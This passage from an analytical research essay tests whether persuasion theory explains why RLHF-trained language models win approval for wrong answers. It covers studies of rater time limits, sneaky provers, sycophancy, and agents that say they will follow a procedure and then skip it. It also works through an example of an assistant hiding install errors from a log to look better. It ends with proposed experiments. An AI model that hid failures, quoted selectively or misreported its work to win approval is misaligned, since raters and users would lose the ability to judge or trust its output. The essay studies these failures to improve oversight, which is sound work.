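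Other models of checking give different curves. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková (2018) studied a buyer who hears from a seller and then decides whether to pay for further research. The seller does best by making the buyer confident enough to skip the research. With a prior of 0.3 and the research cost from one of Matysková's illustrations, this takes a confidence of about 66% instead of 50%. The purchase rate drops from 60% to 45%, and the false positive rate from 43% to 22%. Cheaper checking helps this buyer straight away, but Matysková also gives examples in which the seller responds by revealing much less, leaving the buyer worse off.

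In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking*, Lukyanov and Safaryan find that a sender who addresses a large audience supplies less information when fact-checking becomes easier. In *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, better detection first increases lying and then reduces it. The predicted effect of giving raters more time therefore depends on how the checking works.

### More time for raters versus retraining the policy

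An RLHF-trained policy's weights are fixed while people rate it, so it cannot adapt during the rating. Giving raters six minutes instead of three therefore tests the curve for a fixed sender. To test the curve for a sender that adapts, developers would have to collect new judgements from raters with six minutes, train a new reward model on them, and then retrain the policy.

Even a retrained policy might not behave like Min and Ederer's sender, because a fixed reward model gives it no incentive to hold back on wrong answers. It could make a strong case for every wrong answer from the start. If raters trusted it, the false positive rate would then be 1 − *q* with or without retraining.

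Retraining could also change *q*, which Min and Ederer treat as a property of the detection device that the sender cannot affect. A policy trained on the verdicts of six-minute raters would get more reward for arguments whose flaws take longer than six minutes to find, so false positives could stay high well past the turning point.

Training against careful raters can leave hurried raters worse off. In the table, the sender adapted to nine-minute raters makes a strong case for every wrong answer. Three-minute raters who mistakenly assumed that this sender had adapted to raters like them would approve 80% of its wrong answers. They would approve 43% if that assumption were correct. Users of a finished model may well be more hurried than its paid raters.

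### What limited attention adds

Raters also choose where to look, and a sender can influence that choice. Bloedel and Segal (2019), in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, modelled a receiver who needs more effort to take in more of a message. When both sides want the same decision, the sender can do best with simple messages that focus attention on what matters. A sender who only wants approval may prefer detailed messages, because an inattentive receiver makes more mistakes with them. They get this result when the truth varies along a continuous scale, which resembles an output with many claims more than one with a single right or wrong answer. With only two possible states, the main effect they find is that the sender has to reveal more than it would to a fully attentive receiver in order to attract attention.

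Dall'Ara (2025), in *Persuading an Inattentive and Privately Informed Receiver*, likewise finds that a sender can be pushed to supply more information when attention takes the receiver a little effort. In that model, effort raises the chance that the receiver takes in the message at all. When a rater has the story on screen, several long quotations might use up minutes that the rater would have spent on the rest of it, while a single short one might send the rater straight to the page that supports the answer. If so, doubling the time would help less than the calculation with randomly placed passages implies.

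### Human senders who did not compensate

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler tested the adapting-sender prediction with 240 students at Utah State University. The students played 20 paid rounds of a coloured-ball game like the one Fréchette and colleagues used, with the same payments and one red ball for every two blue ones. Senders had to follow the reporting rule they announced, and a device flagged false reports with 0, 25, 50 or 75% probability, depending on the group.

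With a prior of one third, the turning point in Min and Ederer's formula is *q* = 0.5. Senders should have reported red for half of the blue balls when there was no device, for two thirds when it caught 25% of lies, and for all of them when it caught 50%. But they did not lie noticeably more or less as the device improved. Receivers mostly responded to the evidence as a Bayesian would, so the checking helped them.

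Samad and Rentschler interpret this behaviour as an aversion to lying, and also suggest that senders may be less sophisticated than the theory assumes or may not expect receivers to be Bayesian. A policy trained only on approval may not be averse to lying, and could behave more like the sender in the theory.

### Readers with one minute, two minutes or five

None of the studies described here varies how much time people have to rate an RLHF-trained model. Wen and colleagues set one time limit per task, and their raters used all or nearly all of it, so more time might have changed the raters' verdicts.

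In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) varied judges' time on the same kind of story, using arguments written by people. They paid 14 writers to argue for correct and wrong answers to QuALITY questions and to pick up to three supporting passages for each. Judges saw the arguments for both answers next to the story. In a pilot with 55 crowdworkers, accuracy hardly changed whether the limit was 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Longer limits helped most clearly when judges saw only the story.

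This is weaker evidence against the checking model than it seems. At 250 words a minute, an extra minute covers about 6% of a 3,900-word story. If judges are already right 70% of the time and a newly found passage would correct their remaining errors, accuracy should rise by only about two points, which would be easy to miss. The judges also saw a case for each side, which gave them some protection against a misleading argument besides reading more of the story.

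In the main part of the same study, 194 workers had 90 seconds per question. Their median completion times were 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what they saw, and workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. More time could still help, because the slower workers may have found the task harder.

The same group then allowed five minutes per judgement in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges could abstain but had little incentive to in the condition shown here.

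| | 90 seconds: correct | 5 minutes: correct | 5 minutes: wrong | 5 minutes: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and supporting passages | 72–74% | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Story, passages and arguments | 68–72% | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |

If the judges who abstained would have been right half the time, the five-minute group was about five points more accurate. Selection could explain all of that difference, since these judges were the better half of a larger group. Parrish and colleagues chose them using a pilot in which they had up to five minutes with the story, after reading the passages and any arguments. Their median time in the pilot was 117 seconds, so the longer limit may have made little difference.

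Much larger differences in time do matter. Pang and colleagues' unhurried readers did far better on these stories than those who had 45 seconds to skim, although neither group saw an argument. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found that dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time when the judges could see only the parts of the story that others quoted. Wen and colleagues' raters, with three minutes and the story on screen, approved 41 to 47% of wrong answers even before RLHF. The people and arguments in the two studies differed too much for a firm conclusion, but brief access to the source may help less than one would hope.

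### Checkers that improve during training

The closest experiment to retraining against better raters uses grade-school maths problems instead of stories. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained two language models in alternation in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). In each round, a small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including solutions from earlier rounds. A larger model, the prover, then trained against it. The prover earned its reward for convincing solutions that were correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role.

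Verifiers were harder to fool when they were larger or had trained for more rounds. Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifiers from each round with newly trained provers, including some rewarded only for being convincing. Verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computing power withstood every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 training steps each attack lasted. Some attacks worked on verifiers with a tenth of that computing power until the fourth round. Min and Ederer predict that persuaders will fully compensate for better detection when detection is weak. These provers did not, but nobody knows whether the larger verifiers were already past the turning point.

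Human raters had a strict limit of 45 seconds per solution in every round. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, but less accurate on the sneaky ones. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the drop in accuracy on sneaky solutions comes from a pilot with design flaws. The drop does fit the change in the sneaky prover's solutions, which often contained several obvious mistakes early on and subtler flaws later. In terms of the checking model, training against an improved verifier seems to have lowered *q* for people whose time had not changed. Ordinary RLHF would put less pressure on a policy to lower *q*, because it does not reward answers for being wrong.

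### An experiment that would separate the two curves

A test of the checking model could start from Chandna and colleagues' repaired setup, in which the policy and the reward model both read the whole story. It would need to pay raters differently, because with half of the answers correct and a threshold of 0.5, the curves for fixed and adapting senders are identical. Penalizing raters 7/3 as much for a wrong approval as for a wrong rejection would raise the threshold to 0.7. The sender's best rule when raters don't check would then be to make a strong case for 3/7 of the wrong answers. The turning point would again be at 4/7.

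Researchers would train one policy on the judgements of three-minute raters, and then retrain copies of it on the judgements of raters with six, nine and twelve minutes. Fresh raters would judge the original policy at all four limits, and each copy at the limit it was trained for. These are the predicted false positive rates if *q* again equals the share of a 15-minute story that raters have read:

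| Rating time | Original policy | Policy retrained for that time | Either policy, if it never holds back and raters trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 43% | 43% | 80% |
| 6 minutes | 32% | 43% | 60% |
| 9 minutes | 21% | 40% | 40% |
| 12 minutes | 11% | 20% | 20% |

Of these four limits, nine minutes gives the widest gap between the original and retrained policies, at 19 points. Researchers would need about 95 independent judgements of wrong answers per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adding an equal number of correct answers brings the total to about 57 hours of rating, compared with 150 hours for all of Wen and colleagues' human study. The shorter limits are still necessary because, at nine minutes, a policy that adapts and one that never held back both produce a rate of 40%.

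The researchers should measure *q* directly, because otherwise they could choose values afterwards to fit almost any curve. They could show a separate group of raters wrong answers, each with a strong case, and count how many the raters can refute by pointing to a passage within each time limit. Doing this for both the original and the retrained policies would also show how any adaptation works. If raters refute fewer of the retrained policy's wrong answers in the same nine minutes, training has made its errors harder to find. If they refute as many, but more of its wrong answers come with a strong case, the policy has adapted as Min and Ederer's sender does.

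Half of the raters should get regular feedback on which approved answers were wrong, because the theory assumes that raters know how the policy argues. The experiment should also record false negatives. In the checking model, raters never reject a correct answer, whatever the time limit, but the raters in the main experiment seem to have rejected between a quarter and a half of the correct answers. Extra time might help raters accept correct answers as much as it helps them catch wrong ones.

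## Can simpler explanations account for the same results?

Persuasion models correctly predict that raters approve more wrong answers after RLHF, but so do several simpler accounts. These attribute the increase to what raters cannot see, biases in their ratings, or the model's better writing, and they don't assume a sender whose best rule depends on how a rational receiver will react.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

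*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies RLHF with a human who sees only part of what the policy did. The human forms a belief about the rest and rates the policy's behaviour by its expected value under that belief. RLHF then favours behaviour that looks good to this human, whether or not it is good.

"When Your AIs Deceive You" defines two ways RLHF can go wrong. A policy's overestimation error is how much the human overrates its behaviour on average, and its underestimation error is how much the human underrates it on average. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a larger overestimation error and looks better to the human. It shows *overjustification* if it has a smaller underestimation error but is actually worse, for example because it wastes effort on making good work visible.

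In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the human sees only a log. The assistant can let error messages appear in the log or hide them. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, and take these invented values: 3 for a success, −1 for a failure with a visible error, −2 for a hidden failure, and 0 for not trying. Installing is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average with errors visible, and 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 with errors hidden.

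When the log is empty, the human thinks there is a probability *p* that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes it never tried. An empty log therefore seems worth −2*p*, and hiding errors seems worth

0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2*p* = 1.5 − *p*

The apparent value of hiding errors is more than 1 whenever *p* is below 0.5, so a trusting human rewards the assistant for hiding them. If *p* is 0.2, hiding errors appears to be worth 1.3 but is actually worth 0.5. The overestimation error is 0.8, compared with zero for showing errors, so this is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues simulated their version with an artificial human, and the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion they had calculated.

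In a companion example, RLHF leads to overjustification. A successful installation normally produces no message, but a suspicious human who sees none concludes that the assistant skipped the job. RLHF then favours a long, detailed log, even though the human would rather not read it.

Lang and colleagues prove that if what the human sees depends only on what happened, and RLHF's ideal policy and the truly best policy each fail the other's standard, then RLHF's policy must show at least one of these faults. For answers that are either right or wrong, and raters who give firm verdicts, the reason is simple arithmetic:

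approval rate − correctness = share wrong but approved − share correct but rejected

Any training that raises approval more than correctness must increase the share of answers that are wrong but approved or reduce the share that are correct but rejected. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the gap between approval and correctness widened by 11.2 points with the general reward, mostly because more wrong answers were approved. With the task-specific reward, both shares grew.

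Persuasion models predict both changes, but this account requires only one, so the missing fall in false negatives doesn't count against it. Its prediction is also weaker, because any experiment in which approval rises and correctness stays flat would satisfy it. Its claim about the cause is more testable. If the policy exploits what raters cannot see, showing them more should reduce the overestimation.

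### Biases in the ratings

RLHF can also amplify preferences that have nothing to do with correctness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens for sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper starts from the standard result that, when RLHF penalizes drift from the initial model, ideal training multiplies the probability of each possible output by *e*^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the output's reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

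Suppose that 20% of the initial model's outputs have some trait, and that the average multiplier is four times as large for these outputs as for the others. After training, the share with the trait is

(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 50%

A trait becomes more common exactly when outputs that have it get a larger average multiplier than outputs that don't. Under light training, this means they have a higher average reward. Under heavy training, a few outputs with extremely high rewards can dominate the average multiplier, so a trait can spread even if outputs that have it get a lower average reward.

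Shapira and colleagues trace the reward difference back to the raters' comparisons. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, they take the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing responses get a higher reward on average whenever the average of these logarithms is positive. Strong preferences therefore count for more than weak ones. If 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine pairs but only 5% do in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, and correcting responses get the higher average reward.

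To test this, researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average reward on 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then sampled several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because they had measured the reward difference on a different model's responses. The theory assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation.

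The same mechanism would apply to striking but unrepresentative quotations. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) interprets Wen and colleagues' results similarly, arguing that a flawed reward favoured raters' biases and the policy jumped to the style that scored best. The paper adds no new evidence about the raters.

The formula for a trait's spread can also be written simply in terms of odds. In the example, the odds of the trait rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four. If the trait is "this rater would approve the output", training multiplies the odds of approval. Multiplying those odds by 2.5 for wrong answers roughly reproduces the false positive rates in all three of Wen and colleagues' setups, so a biased reward could explain the rates about as well as choosing the better of two arguments.

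If the same factor applied to correct answers, the false negative rate with the task-specific reward would fall from about 45% to 25%, but the estimates suggest that it rose. To explain this, the bias would have to favour something that helps wrong answers without helping correct ones.

Vagueness may be a simpler explanation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models' preferences differed most from people's for vague and jargon-heavy responses, with a calibration error above 50%. A vague argument gives a rater fewer claims to refute or confirm. Training towards vagueness could therefore raise both false positives and false negatives, a combination that no persuasion model in this comparison predicts. Nobody has measured whether the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study became vaguer.

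Biased ratings can explain many patterns, so this explanation is hard to refute unless researchers identify the favoured trait beforehand. They have identified length as one such trait, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) recounts that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the rating data. Shapira and colleagues' method could test whether biased ratings also explain cherry-picking, by scoring selective and balanced arguments before training and predicting which questions will get worse answers.

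### Better writing

Perhaps training only made the arguments more fluent and consistent. If better writing raises approval by 10 percentage points for both correct and wrong answers, false positives rise by 10 points and false negatives fall by 10. When half of the answers are correct, the evaluation error rate does not change.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in a preregistered experiment that explanations made participants rely more on an AI system's answers, both correct and incorrect. Participants answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether its answers came with an explanation and whether they came with clickable sources. Explanations add claims and figures as well as fluent prose, so the result does not isolate the effect of style.

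In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the type of explanation affected neither participants' confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. Average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 in every group, including the one that saw no explanation. These are self-reports, and people may rely on explanations more than they realise.

Content also seems to matter. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) compared 57 features of AI explanations in a quiz game and found that grounding in evidence was among the best predictors of both whether an answer was correct and which explanation players chose. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who knew something about a problem but doubted they could solve it were least likely to accept wrong answers when the explanation gave both sides. Style alone would not explain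 why two-sided explanations help.

The table compares each account's predictions with the estimates from Wen and colleagues' experiment. The numbers are for task-specific reading, general reading and programming, in that order.

| Account | Approval | False positives | False negatives | Evaluation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic persuasion model | Rise | Rise | Fall | Can rise, up to the rate from ignoring the argument |
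| Partial observation | Rises relative to correctness | Rise, unless false negatives fall | Fall, unless false positives rise | Either direction |
| Biased ratings | Rises if raters share the reward's bias | Depend on the favoured trait | Depend on the favoured trait | Either direction |
| Better writing | Rises | Rise | Fall | Unchanged if half of the answers are correct and both kinds gain equally |
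| Estimated change (points) | +6, +9, +14 | +24, +24, +18 | +10, −2, 0 | +16, +7, +14 |

The better-writing explanation mispredicts false negatives, just as the persuasion models do, and its simplest version also mispredicts evaluation errors. The partial-observation and biased-ratings explanations are consistent with the results mainly because they rule out fewer outcomes. These four rates therefore give no reason to prefer a persuasion model or any one of the simpler explanations.

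### When does a trained policy act like the model's sender?

In the basic persuasion model, the rater knows the policy's rule and reasons correctly about it. Lang and colleagues point out that if the human in their model did the same, behaviour would on average look as good as it is, and RLHF would not favour misleading behaviour. In the software example, a human who knew that the assistant always hides errors would treat every empty log as a failure, so hiding errors would appear to be worth 0.5, its true value.

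The courtroom example is consistent with this, although the prosecutor gains even when the judge knows the rule. The judge's probability of guilt still averages 0.3, her prior, and the prosecutor gains only because a probability of 0.5 is enough for a conviction. If his reward were proportional to her probability instead, every rule would give him the same average reward. Lang and colleagues' human gives ratings of this proportional kind. A yes-or-no verdict therefore gives a policy an incentive that a probability rating would not, provided the raters understand the policy.

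A policy does not have to reason about raters to reach the sender's best rule. Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, prove that a sender can learn a nearly optimal rule by observing only whether the receiver acts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their bound on the sender's average loss per round is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. But their sender commits to a rule in every round, and the receiver responds to that rule. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) assumes less about the receiver, who estimates the rule from samples and so is closer to an experienced rater.

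RLHF could approximate the conditions that persuasion models assume if raters got regular feedback and developers collected new verdicts each time the policy changed. The policy would also need to know enough about the truth to treat correct and wrong answers differently. With a fixed reward model, the reward doesn't keep the policy within the Bayesian limit.

The drift penalty may happen to stop a policy close to the sender's best rule. In an earlier example, a policy was right on 40 of 100 questions and initially made a strong case for 70% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the sender's best rule raises these shares to 100% and 67%. A fixed reward that multiplies the odds of a strong case by eight raises them to 95% and 67%. Raters who approve every strong case would approve 78% of answers under the fixed reward and 80% under the best rule. It would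 be hard to distinguish the two policies with an experiment at one setting, even though only the penalty stops the second one from going further.

### Is RLHF text an optimal persuasion signal?

*The Compliance Gap* argues that RLHF shapes a model's words into a persuasion-optimal signal. Its evidence comes from AI agents that promise to follow a procedure and then don't. In the main test, six commercial or openly available models were asked to check 50 files by opening them one at a time. When the instruction had no extra emphasis, the models complied in none of the 60 sessions, although they usually said they would.

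The paper compares deployed models with one another, not the same model before and after RLHF, so it cannot show that RLHF caused the behaviour. Its first theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the text. The agent therefore gets the same reward whether it opens the files individually or in one batch, and has no incentive to follow the procedure. This is a reason to expect shortcuts, but it does not show that the accompanying text is the best possible way to persuade a rater. Removing the batch tools raised compliance from 0% to 75%, which suggests convenience matters a great deal.

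The human ratings are also a poor match for optimal persuasion. Nine people read the text of 29 pairs of sessions without seeing what the agents had done. Their agreement score was only 0.13, where 0 is chance. Their majority verdict missed all 15 sessions in which the agent had complied, a false negative rate of 100%. Under the sender's best rule, that rate should have been 0%.

The paper says in one passage that the low agreement is exactly what cheap talk would produce when it conveys no information, but later treats the same figure as characteristic of successful persuasion. Because the figure fits both explanations, it cannot favour either one. To show optimal persuasion, the study would have needed the raters' prior and threshold, and evidence that other ways of reporting would have won less approval.

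The second theorem does not fill this gap, because it covers only the part of an agent's behaviour that is statistically independent of its text. No reader can recover that part, but the text could still reveal much about the rest. Language models that judged the same sessions from text alone were right 40 to 53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three categories.

### Results that would favour a persuasion model

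The most useful test would vary the raters' approval threshold by changing the penalty for wrong approvals. The policy in the drift-penalty calculation is right on 40 of 100 questions. Before training, a rater who knows how it argues should assign a probability of 0.70 to an answer being right if it comes with a strong case. Raters with any threshold up to 0.70 will therefore approve strong cases from the initial policy, and their verdicts will produce the same reward model. Raters with a higher threshold will reject even strong cases, so the reward will not favor any change in the policy.

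| Approval threshold | Wrong answers with a strong case: persuasion model | Wrong answers with a strong case: one round of RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 44% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 20% |

The last column uses the factor of eight from the earlier calculation. Real raters differ in their beliefs, so the actual drop would be more gradual than the column shows. But a steady decline between 0.5 and 0.7 that followed the persuasion formula would be hard to explain with the rival accounts. If better writing were the explanation, strong cases for wrong answers should appear at the same rate whatever the penalty.

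Researchers could also vary the prior by changing the difficulty of the questions and telling raters how often the policy is right. At a threshold of 0.5, the persuasion model predicts that lowering the share of right answers from 40% to 25% would cut the share of wrong answers with a strong case from 67% to 33%. With one round of RLHF, 67% of wrong answers would still have a strong case, because the initial policy's strong cases would barely convince a rater even at the lower prior.

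The closest existing evidence on priors comes from Cheng and You, who found that language-model receivers with medium to high initial confidence in a claim generally moved furthest towards it. They see this as support for the theory's prediction that persuasion works best at intermediate priors. But they did not train separate senders for receivers with different priors, so the result does not show that a sender adapts its rule to the receiver's prior. The effect also varied widely between receivers. After a single message from DeepSeek-R1, one receiver moved by an average of 1.48 points on a seven-point scale and another by 0.23.

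Another test would be to reward the policy for the probability raters give that its answer is correct, instead of for a yes-or-no verdict. If raters know how the policy argues, a persuasion model predicts that this change removes the gain from making strong cases for wrong answers. If biases towards fluent or flattering text explain the results, the policy would still gain, because those biases would raise the stated probability too.

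An experiment could test the effects of quotations and writing style separately. Editors would rewrite the initial policy's arguments in the trained policy's style, and the trained policy's arguments in the initial style, keeping each argument's original quotations. If wrong answers won more approval when written in the trained policy's style, better writing would be the more likely explanation. If they won more approval with the trained policy's quotations, those quotations were genuine, and the trained policy left out contrary passages more often when its answer was wrong, then selective quotation would have contributed to approval in a way that fluency does not explain.
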